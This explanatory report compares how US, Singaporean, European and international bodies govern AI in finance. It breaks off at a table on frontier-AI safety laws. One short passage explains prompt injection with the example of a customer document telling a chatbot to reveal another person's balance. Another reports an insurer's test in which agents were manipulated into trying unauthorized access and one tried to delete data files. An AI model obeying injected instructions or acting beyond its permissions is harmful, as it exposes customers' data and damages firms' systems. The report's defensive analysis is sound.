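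A bank starts with a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages, rather than with all 230 controls. The questionnaire covers governance, the effect of AI on the business, how the bank deploys AI, its use of outside suppliers, its goals and the sensitivity of its data. The bank first reads six statements describing the most advanced stage. If any of them applies, it belongs in that stage. Otherwise it moves down a stage and does the same.

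The table combines KPMG's descriptions of the stages with FTI Consulting's figures, and adds an illustration from customer service.

| Stage | Use of AI | Customer-service example | Objectives that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | None in critical functions or decisions | Staff answer questions using older software | 21 |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, away from customers and sensitive data | A tool helps staff find internal instructions | 126 |
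| Evolving | AI affects some outcomes but not critical decisions | A public chatbot directs customers to a help desk | 193 |
| Embedded | AI makes decisions by itself in critical functions, using sensitive data | An agent reads customers' accounts and decides on refunds | 230 |

As written, the method is strict, because one advanced use can move the whole bank to a higher stage. If a single team lets an agent decide on refunds, the bank cannot stay in the Minimal stage, even if it uses AI cautiously elsewhere. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* notes that banks at the early stages do not have to spend money on controls that don't yet apply to them.

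Each bank classifies itself. FTI Consulting gives the example of a mid-sized bank with a chatbot that directs customers to a help desk and a ChatGPT service that all employees can use. FTI thinks the Evolving stage probably does not fit, since AI makes no important decisions at this bank and is not meant to handle very sensitive data in public, so the bank could call itself Minimal. FTI still recommends Evolving as the cautious choice, because an employee might paste customers' data into ChatGPT.

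KPMG's summary supports Evolving more strongly, because it describes AI at the Minimal stage as not facing customers. Even this simple case is therefore open to dispute, and the choice of stage changes the number of objectives by 67.

A bank saves work by choosing the lower stage. German banks had a similar incentive when their own estimates determined their capital requirements, and those estimates turned out to be too low. The incentive is weaker here because the choice of stage doesn't affect a bank's capital requirements and the objectives are voluntary. It would grow if examiners began to expect banks to meet every objective for their stage.

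The steps are also hard to follow in order, because a bank can't complete the questionnaire accurately until it knows where its staff use AI, and compiling an inventory of those uses is one of the controls. FTI Consulting recommends making a rough inventory first, including tools that employees use without permission and AI features in software bought for another purpose.

### A chatbot and a credit model

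Many of the controls that apply to the chatbot resemble those that banks already use for outside suppliers. Before buying the chatbot, the bank evaluates the supplier's security and privacy (GV-6.1.1) and agrees on service levels (GV-6.2.3). Once customers are using it, the bank monitors its performance (MS-2.4.1) and follows a set procedure when something goes wrong (MG-4.1.6).

Suppose the chatbot starts telling customers they have 90 days to dispute a payment when they have only 60. Monitoring should reveal the error, and staff following the incident procedure should correct it and contact the affected customers. But KPMG calls the framework's implementation guidance a "directional starting point", so the bank still has to decide how many conversations to check and how many wrong answers are too many.

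Employees' use of ChatGPT requires other controls, because the bank may not know what they use it for. One employee might summarise a public report and another a loan application. FTI Consulting identifies a policy on acceptable use (GV-1.2.3), rules on keeping and deleting data (GV-1.1.6) and policies for human supervision of AI (GV-3.2.1). Supervision would matter even more if the bank later let its chatbot decide on refunds, since a mistake would then affect payments as well as mislead someone.

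A bank that lets a model approve or refuse loans by itself would be in the Embedded stage, where all 230 objectives apply. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes controls that require a bank to document how it developed a model, test it for bias, have independent staff validate it and watch for declining accuracy. Several of these controls overlap with existing law, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. The bank itself decides how explainable the model must be, in proportion to the risk.

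An evidence guide of more than 400 pages gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, for a total of 1,150 example controls. Banks are supposed to choose from these controls and adapt them, and the guide does not guarantee that they will satisfy a regulator or auditor. It encourages banks to weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it. This is sensible advice for a small bank, but a reluctant bank could also use it to justify producing little evidence.

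### Could an examiner fail a bank?

The wording of some objectives would make them hard to enforce even if they were law. Under GV-1.1.1, a bank "identifies, monitors, and integrates applicable laws, regulations, contractual obligations, and sector requirements" into its policies and operations for AI. If a bank's chatbot breaks a privacy law, an examiner can cite that law and does not need the objective. If the bank has broken no law, the examiner would have to show that its compliance process was inadequate, and the objective does not define what counts as adequate.

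GV-1.2.3 is easier to check. In Illinois Lawyer Now's summary, a bank "develops an AI Acceptable Use Policy". A bank with no policy clearly falls short, but a single vague sentence would arguably meet the objective, even if it did not tell employees whether they could put customers' data into ChatGPT. An examiner who called such a policy useless would be relying on their own judgement, not on the objective.

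The legal obstacle is larger than the problem of wording, because a private framework can hardly carry more legal weight than the banking agencies' own guidance. In April 2026 the agencies stated that failure to follow their guidance on models "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound" practices that result from poor management of models.

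Like other soft law, it could still help an examiner show that a practice is unsound, for instance if a bank does not monitor its chatbots but most banks of a similar size do.

Lowenstein Sandler, which advises companies on such matters, predicts that examiners will go further and work through the objectives in a spreadsheet, asking who is responsible for each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. The prediction is plausible because the OCC linked its own examination procedures to the cybersecurity profile, but it is not evidence that examiners have done this.

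Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on federal regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticising banks. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-related risks. If examiners need stronger grounds to criticise a bank, failure to follow an industry text that creates no duty will rarely justify criticism.

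### The exclusion in the model guidance

From 2011, American banks followed general supervisory guidance on how to check their models. Because the guidance predated today's generative AI, it did not exclude the technology. FTI Consulting assumes that a bank would probably have put a customer chatbot through its model risk management process. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance.

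The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Sound practice includes testing a model, validating it (generally before first use), monitoring it and comparing its results with actual outcomes. It also includes "effective challenge", which is criticism of the model by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

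A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the exclusion and also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

| System | 2026 model guidance | Banks' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model that scores loan applicants | Covered | Covered |
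| Language model that reads an application and recommends a decision | Excluded | Covered |
| Customer chatbot built on a language model | Excluded | Covered |
| Agent that decides on refunds | Excluded | Covered |

The exclusion matters most for the second system in the table, the language model that gives each applicant a risk score. It does the same job as a conventional credit model, but its reasoning is usually harder to check. A bank could replace a covered model with an excluded one and use it for the same decisions. The exclusion matters less for the chatbot, because its replies are not quantitative estimates and might have fallen outside the definition of a model anyway.

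Regulators had a reasonable case for waiting. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, but if they had written detailed expectations for AI agents in early 2026, they might have had to replace them within months. In the same footnote, the agencies also said that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, which includes these systems.

However, banks are likely to use the excluded systems for more important work. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), an OCC report said that banks might consider expanding generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions". The OCC report also listed difficulties, including poor explainability, corrupted data and validation methods that are still developing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*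 objects that the agencies have left bankers to resolve many AI concerns on their own, especially about agents.

Banks' customers lost no enforceable protection when April's new guidance left out chatbots, because banks face no criticism for departing from the guidance even where it applies. But including chatbots would have given examiners and banks a common public text. Without one, the banks' framework became the obvious substitute.

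The revision also made part of the framework out of date within two months of the framework's release. KPMG lists the 2011 guidance among the framework's main references, and ZwillGen reports that some objectives call for risk assessments consistent with model risk management. The agencies withdrew that guidance in April, and its replacement does not apply to the AI that a bank would use the framework to assess.

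### Regulators and states respond

In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request gathers comments but does not itself set rules. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman told a meeting of regulators on 1 May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the use of these systems.

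In June the request was still a plan. Regulators were asking banks, in writing and in conversation, how they used AI, but were not yet telling them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

State supervisors produced more specific guidance. On 16 September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group had published questions for examiners to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, many of them well below the $30 billion in assets at which the federal guidance becomes most relevant. The playbook gives examiners at those banks a public starting point, so they don't need to borrow the industry's.

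A week later, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system, as Pape (2026) reported on 24 September in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Pape contrasts their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and reports that the attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

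The next day, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, took a different view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026). He accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules, but argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely.

Harker has a good point about legal power. An examiner who finds that a bank cannot control its refund agent can call this an unsafe practice without waiting for a rule on agents. But general powers work only if agencies use them, and policies that discourage criticism make this less likely. General powers also give banks little advance notice of what examiners will require. Two examiners could reasonably disagree about whether a person must approve each payment the refund agent makes, and a written rule would settle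 the question for every bank.

The OCC (2026) has since done part of this work itself, with a framework meant to help examiners evaluate banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. Its 16 components include permitted uses, testing, supplier risk, internal audit and human control. The OCC distinguishes a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop". In common usage, the first approves each action, while the second watches the system and can step in.

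This framework covers both the chatbot and the credit model. The OCC labels the controls and risk tiers "illustrative", so examiners still have to decide what a particular bank needs. But they now have a government text on many of the same subjects as the institute's 230 objectives, so the industry's version is less likely to become the standard simply because no other exists.

Regulators' concern seems to have grown during the autumn. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

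### Banks and their suppliers

Many banks buy their AI from technology companies and can't inspect how it works, so the institute intended its framework for suppliers as well. ZwillGen reports that the framework covers checks on where a supplier's data came from, contract terms against its misuse, and disclosure of the supplier's subcontractors.

These terms could spread through contracts, as the card networks' security standard did. But the card networks could require merchants to comply in order to take cards, while a community bank has little power over a large AI company. If the company refuses to disclose its subcontractors, the bank may have to accept that or give up the product.

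The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) brings banks and technology companies together. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects. Its AI Governance Framework is a public catalogue that pairs risks with mitigations, and is more like an engineer's manual than the institute's text is.

One risk in the catalogue is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, a customer might send a chatbot a document containing an instruction to reveal someone else's balance. The mitigations include filtering what passes between the user, the application and the model. The catalogue also links its entries to outside texts such as NIST's guidance and the European Union's AI Act.

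FINOS members are also developing common controls for AI services. A cloud company could then show once that it meets a control, instead of answering the same question from every bank. This would save work for both sides and might give small banks protections they could not negotiate alone. The risk is that suppliers help decide what their customers may demand of them.

### Explainability and shared suppliers

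The Cyber Risk Institute has sought recognition for its framework abroad. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, the institute asked the board, an international body of financial authorities, to refer to the framework alongside NIST's in its final report. A citation would give the framework standing with supervisors who had no part in writing it.

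In the same response, the institute asked the board to relax its expectations on explainability. It argued that banks may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reached a decision, and wanted supervisors to rely mainly on governance, testing, monitoring and documentation. It said a bank could compensate for an opaque model by checking its inputs and outputs, introducing it in steps and limiting what it may do.

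This argument is good when applied to a chatbot or a fraud detector, where a record of accurate results may be more useful than an explanation of one answer. It is much weaker for credit. American lenders generally have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and applicants cannot correct a mistake in the data without knowing which data mattered. A consumer group would probably have raised this objection during drafting.

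The institute also acknowledged limits to the controls that each bank applies by itself. If many banks depend on the same few AI models, one failure could spread across the financial system. For example, if 500 banks used one company's model to detect fraud and an update made it block legitimate payments, they would all have the problem at once, even if each had checked the supplier, monitored the model and prepared for incidents. The institute told the board that such risks require coordinated oversight of the whole system.

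It also left open how a bank should assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its intended scope, and what happens when agents at different institutions interact, since neither institution sees the whole exchange. The banks' framework covers agents that the federal model guidance excludes, but the institute expects sound practice to change as these systems develop.

### Adoption so far

There is little evidence that banks use the framework. The institute offers it free, and consultants and law firms quickly published advice on how to apply it. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, the institute said that referring to the framework would keep the board's guidance in line with "current industry execution", but it did not say how many institutions use it. More than 100 institutions took part in the drafting, which shows interest but does not show that they have put the controls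 in place.

FTI Consulting warns that applying the framework is a "heavy lift" because legal, technology, personnel and other departments must work together. A bank in the Evolving stage has 193 objectives to validate or put into practice. Large banks probably had many of these controls already. The framework would raise the minimum level of safety mainly by changing what small and careless banks do, but these banks have the fewest staff to spare for the work.

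No study appears to have measured whether the framework reduces errors, discrimination or security incidents. A useful study would need data on when each bank adopted particular controls and how often its AI systems harmed customers, including at banks that never used the framework. It would also need to account for how much AI each bank uses. The banks that apply all 230 objectives are supposed to be the ones that give AI the most important work, so they could report more incidents than other banks even if the controls worked.

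## AI guidance written by financial supervisors

American bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their model guidance, and the banks' own framework covered some of what was missing. Some other authorities wrote their own texts, which differed in how firm they were and how soon firms had to act. In July 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks to close AI-related gaps in their cybersecurity by the end of October. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October and gave firms up to two years to meet them. Eight days later the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body of financial authorities, published twelve recommended practices, which it offered as suggestions.

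### Singapore's principles and how to test them

As early as 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, as Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* recounts. A committee that included people from financial firms helped develop them. Under one principle, a firm's AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage any group of people unless the firm can justify them.

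A bank can't test a credit model against the fairness principle of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) until it has decided what counts as a disadvantage. In 2019 MAS set up Veritas, a consortium of financial and technology firms, to develop methods, starting with credit scoring and marketing. Under the consortium's five-part fairness method, a firm describes what the system is for, checks the data and the model for unintended bias, measures any disadvantage, justifies its use of personal attributes such as age, and plans how to monitor the system.

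The measuring step is the hardest, because reasonable measures can disagree. The table shows an invented credit model applied to two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Approved, and would repay | 630 | 450 |
| Approved, but would default | 30 | 50 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 66% | 50% |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 90% | 90% |

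Group B is at a disadvantage if the bank compares approval rates, but not if it compares how the model treats people who would repay. The bank has to estimate the second measure because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

Veritas gave firms a procedure for choosing a fairness measure and recording their reasons, and later free software to do the calculations. The consortium made the fairness principle testable but no stricter, because each firm still decided how large a gap was acceptable. Two banks with identical figures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether their models were fair.

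### A draft before the handbook

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed its guidelines on 13 November 2025. They covered oversight, risk management systems, controls throughout an AI system's life, and the staff and skills a firm needs, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). MAS had reviewed how the main banks used AI in 2024 and talked to firms before drafting. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but detailed enough that many firms would have to do major compliance work.

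Industry groups then wrote handbooks on AI. According to Mondo Visione, MAS launched the MindForge project in mid-2023 to strengthen AI risk management, and the project first studied the risks of generative AI. On 20 March 2026 MAS published a toolkit covering AI in general, which Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* attributes to a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital-markets firms and others. The toolkit includes a handbook and case studies from participating firms. Four days later a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on generative AI, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

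The MindForge handbook follows the structure of MAS's draft guidelines, including an inventory of every use of AI and an assessment of how much harm each use could do. Firms in Singapore had to explain how to meet expectations that a public authority had already written down, whereas in the United States the banks' framework had come first. The Singapore firms could still influence the final guidelines, because MAS was reading comments on its draft when the handbook appeared.

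MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. The clearest change from the draft is that firms have longer to meet some of the expectations. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes a single 12-month transition period in the draft. In the final version, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls for individual systems and on staff and skills apply from 7 October 2028.

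Firms therefore got an extra year for what is probably the most expensive part. The delay makes practical sense because a bank has to know where it uses AI before it can choose controls for each use. But customers may wait almost three years from the first draft for the protections that most directly affect a chatbot or credit model. By then, newer systems will have replaced many of those the drafters had in mind.

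### Who answers for a supplier's AI

The 2018 principles already made firms accountable for AI models they obtained from outside as well as for those they built. The 2025 draft listed the management of third-party AI risks among the controls a firm should apply in proportion to the harm a system could do. The final guidelines made it one of four key expectations, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm is accountable for AI used in the services it delivers, including AI that a third party develops, operates or provides.

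The newer wording covers more. In 2018 a typical case was a bank that bought a credit model and ran it on its own computers. Now a bank may pay a supplier to run a customer chatbot on a model that belongs to a third company, which can update it without asking the bank or the supplier. If the update makes the chatbot give wrong advice, the bank can't defend itself to MAS by saying that it neither built nor operated the system. MAS also set a date from which its supervisors will expect to see the work done, which no consortium could do.

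Less has changed for customers. The 2018 principles also called for a channel for people to question an AI-driven decision and ask for a review. None of the four key expectations concerns such a channel. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* notes that the draft guidelines are meant to complement the older principles, so MAS has not withdrawn this one. But the right to ask for a review apparently has not gained a deadline or a place near the top of the supervisors' list, as the supplier rule has.

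MAS guidelines are not law, so a firm that departs from them commits no offence and pays no fine, but MAS may take the departure into account when it assesses the firm's risk. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than the American model guidance, because American supervisors promised not to criticise banks for departing from it.

### Agents, where industry went first

For AI agents, the order is closer to the American one. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) calls the framework "industry-developed". The framework adds checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. Firms have tested the idea in areas including payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

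Suppose a firm lets an agent pay invoices of up to $10,000. If the agent proposes a $50,000 transfer, the checkpoint blocks it without an employee having to watch, which helps when agents act faster than people can follow. But the protection depends on how carefully each firm sets its limits. A $9,000 payment to a fraudster would pass unless the firm had also restricted who could be paid.

MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The firms that tested the checkpoints will then have a working design and results to show, and anyone who wants a different approach will have to argue against a system already in use. In the meantime, the general guidelines also cover agents, so the industry's paper is not the only guidance on them.

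### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB has less power than MAS. It coordinates the work of national authorities, and its decisions are not binding. In its consultation report of 10 June 2026, the FSB called its twelve practices a "menu" from which firms could choose, though it strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them.

In the June version, four practices concerned the whole organisation: the board's role, clear responsibilities, a framework for managing risk, and the ability to adapt. Six concerned particular uses of AI, from assessing risk and choosing a model to testing it and keeping people in control. The last two dealt with cybersecurity and suppliers. The law firm Orrick (2026) points out that the FSB did not design the practices for the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, although some would help.

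The FSB drew on contributions from financial firms and their technology vendors, and illustrated the practices with case studies of what firms were already doing. It then invited comments until 22 July and published the final version, with the same number of practices, on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) reports that the revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

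The core of the guidance changed little, including the practice on explainability, even though the Cyber Risk Institute had asked the FSB to relax its expectations on this point.

| | Explainability |
|---|---|
| June draft | Understand how explainable different types of AI are. If appropriate and feasible, adopt more explainable AI or consider compensating controls |
| October version, as DIGIT summarises it | Understand how systems produce outcomes. Favour explainable models where appropriate, and add controls where transparency is limited |

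The two versions are nearly the same in substance, and since the second is a journalist's paraphrase, the small differences in wording prove nothing. The FSB kept its preference for explainable models, but the June draft already allowed banks to use other controls if they decided that an explainable model was not feasible.

### The case for flexible guidance

The industry liked the draft. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance, the association of large international banks, called the draft's treatment of benefits and risks "fair and balanced". Its members particularly welcomed the point that not adopting AI can also be risky. For example, a bank that does not use AI to detect fraud may miss thefts that a competitor would catch. UK Finance (2026), a British trade association, offered its comments to support clarity "rather than to propose additional requirements".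 In Singapore, ASIFMA (2026), the securities industry's regional association, said it strongly supported MAS's objective.

The best argument for flexibility is that financial firms use AI in very different ways. An insurer that summarises documents with a language model does not need the same controls as a bank whose AI agents move money. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly, and a rule that names a technique may still require it long after a better one exists. GFMA's *Response to Consultation*, from a global association of financial-markets firms, therefore urged the FSB to keep its approach proportionate and technology-neutral.

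International banks also have a reason to want similar rules across countries. A bank in 20 countries could face 20 sets of demands about the same model, and meeting them all would cost money without making the model proportionately safer. The Institute of International Bankers and the Bank Policy Institute, the parent of the Cyber Risk Institute, hoped the FSB would bring national rules closer together and predicted that its practices would be "instructive to banking regulators globally" (2026). The law firm Skadden also expects the practices to affect supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). The industry's comments on a voluntary text could therefore affect what supervisors later expect of every firm.

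### Better Markets' objection

In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, calls flexible, technology-neutral drafting the correct choice for a fast-moving field. But it objects that the firms choosing among the options have a commercial reason to move fast, so the result may be a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". GFMA, a trade association, had welcomed the same flexibility because it let firms adapt their existing processes.

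The objection is strongest where the harm falls on someone other than the firm. A lender has a strong incentive to avoid bad loans, but much less to look for good borrowers it has wrongly refused. Better Markets cites a student-loan lender that paid $2.5 million in 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. The lender's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which, according to Better Markets, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants even when their own credit was strong. The default rate may help predict whether an applicant will repay, so a lender that tested its model only for accuracy would have no reason to remove it.

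Better Markets proposed several changes that would leave the text flexible but make it harder to ignore:

- For every high-risk use, a named senior person should answer for the outcome, even if nobody can explain a particular decision.
- The FSB should review the practices at least every 18 to 24 months.
- Firms should have to justify letting an agent act alone on customers' money.
- The risk of a use, and not the size of the firm, should set the minimum level of control.

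The last proposal exposes a weakness in the June draft, which suggested that smaller firms and lower-risk uses might need only some of the practices. A small lender that lets AI decide every loan could cite its size to justify adopting fewer practices, although its applicants face more danger than the customers of a giant bank that uses AI to summarise memos. According to DIGIT, the final version still allows lighter treatment for smaller organisations. DIGIT's summary of the accountability practice mentions clear responsibilities and governance structures, but not a named person.

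Another complaint was that nearly all the case studies in the draft were success stories, such as a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses. Better Markets found only one case of restraint, in which a bank declined to use an underperforming model. It wanted examples of systems that firms had withdrawn or restricted after something went wrong. The October report does contain a useful warning. In testing, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

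Better Markets also complained that such consultations draw responses "overwhelmingly" from the industry and its vendors. The first 14 names on the FSB's (2026) alphabetical list of respondents fit that description fairly well. Five are associations of banks, insurers or investment firms, several others appear to be AI companies, and none is a consumer group. These names are only a small part of the list. The FSB can't make consumer groups respond, but it could seek their views before it drafts, as it did with firms and their vendors.

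The FSB has no power to punish a bank, so part of the criticism should not be directed at it. Better Markets recognises this and asks national authorities to turn the practices into expectations "with teeth". Whether the FSB's list of practices raises minimum safety standards depends on whether those authorities do so.

### The ECB's October deadline

The ECB was more direct. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reported on 7 July 2026 that the ECB had instructed banks to fix AI-related cyber gaps by 31 October. The order covered the European units of four American groups, JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and Pape presented it as a preview of what American regulators might eventually demand.

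The problem is urgent partly because some AI models can now find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. A bank that once had months to repair an obscure flaw may now have much less time before a criminal finds it. A voluntary practice without a deadline is poorly suited to this danger.

The ECB could issue its July instruction without a new law on AI, probably by relying on its existing supervisory powers and the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act. It has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, and European law lets it require a bank to correct weaknesses in its risk management. The Act, which has applied since January 2025, obliges banks to manage technology risk, test their systems and oversee their suppliers.

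The force of a supervisor's instruction depends on its legal form. A supervisor's letter puts pressure on a bank but does not by itself create a legal duty. If the ECB adopts a formal decision and a bank misses the deadline, the ECB can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. In 2025 it charged ABANCA, a Spanish bank, €187,650 for finishing an assessment of its climate risks late. The ECB had first set out its expectations on climate risk in a non-binding guide in 2020, so such guidance can become binding if the same authority later sets a deadline in a formal decision.

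A deadline for repairing gaps also requires a list of them. A bank can't shorten that list if the ECB's examiners found the gaps, but if each bank looked for its own, the one that searched least carefully would have the least to repair. A similar incentive led German banks to underestimate defaults.

The deadline passed five weeks ago. Outsiders can't tell which banks met it, because supervisors normally keep their findings about individual banks confidential. Any repairs may have helped customers in other countries too, because large groups often share systems across borders. In October, reporters described tougher scrutiny by banking regulators, which suggests the ECB was not alone in wanting more than voluntary practices. But the reports relied on anonymous accounts of regulators' plans, which are weaker evidence than a published rule.

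### Precision, deadlines and sanctions compared

| | MAS guidelines | FSB practices | ECB instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What firms should do | Meet stated expectations for all AI, in proportion to risk | Choose relevant practices from twelve | Close AI-related gaps in cybersecurity |
| Deadline | October 2027 and October 2028 | None | 31 October 2026 |
| Consequence of falling short | No fine, but possibly a worse risk assessment | None from the FSB | Daily penalties if a formal decision backs it |
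| Industry's share in the text | Discussions and comments, then handbooks on how to comply | Contributions, case studies and comments | No reported part |

The text with the most industry involvement before publication is also the least strict, but three cases are too few to show that the involvement made it so. The FSB could not have set a binding deadline even without industry input. The ECB had a narrower problem, and it is easier to set a deadline for repairing a security fault than for making a credit model fair.

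Singapore's arrangement is the most useful of the three for judging industry's role. Firms supplied test methods, case studies and a handbook, much as the Federal Reserve's committee supplied contract terms for the end of LIBOR, while the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) set the purpose and deadlines. The weakness is that banks still decide how to meet the expectations. MAS can require a bank to assess fairness, but the bank chooses the measure and how large a gap between groups is acceptable, using methods that a consortium of banks helped to write.

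None of the three has published evidence of fewer errors, breaches or unfair decisions, and it is too early to expect any from Singapore. Measuring the effect there will be difficult even after 2028. MAS phased in its guidelines by subject rather than by firm, so every bank will reach each deadline on the same day, and there will be no similar group of Singaporean banks outside the rules to compare them with. MAS could partly make up for the lack of a comparison group by collecting figures on AI incidents before October 2027.

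## AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks in legislation

Developers of frontier AI models published safety frameworks before legislators required them, whereas Singapore's central bank set out its expectations before banks published handbooks on how to meet them. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy identifying the abilities it considered dangerous and the safeguards it would need before going further. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have since required large developers to have such a policy, but have mostly let them decide what it contains.

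### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

In a safety framework, a developer names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, tests new models for it and promises particular safeguards for any model that has it. The capability might be, for example, giving substantial help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Testers could give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare their plans. If the group with the model did much better, the developer would have to block requests for such help before release. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

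Anthropic called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. The first version required new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI.

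Anthropic also chose the thresholds, designed the tests and judged the results. Banks that estimate their own risks for capital rules have some of the same freedom, but they must put their estimates into a regulator's formula and get their models approved.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, in July 2023. It publishes reports on how to test models and what a safety framework should contain, but it does not police its members' frameworks. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

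In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to assess its models before deployment and to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

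Several signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of such policies, later listed 12 companies with published frameworks, although the number of signatories had risen to 20 by then.

### Three laws

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote it, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including the developers. Companies may sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the act. Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

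California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 left out earlier proposals for third-party audits and a "kill switch". Anthropic supported SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments. Anthropic already published the main document the bill required.

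New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed more before taking effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed fines of up to $30 million (Mintz, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

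The amendments, signed in March 2026, removed the prohibition and brought most of the act into line with California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and regulatory oversight among the remaining differences.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
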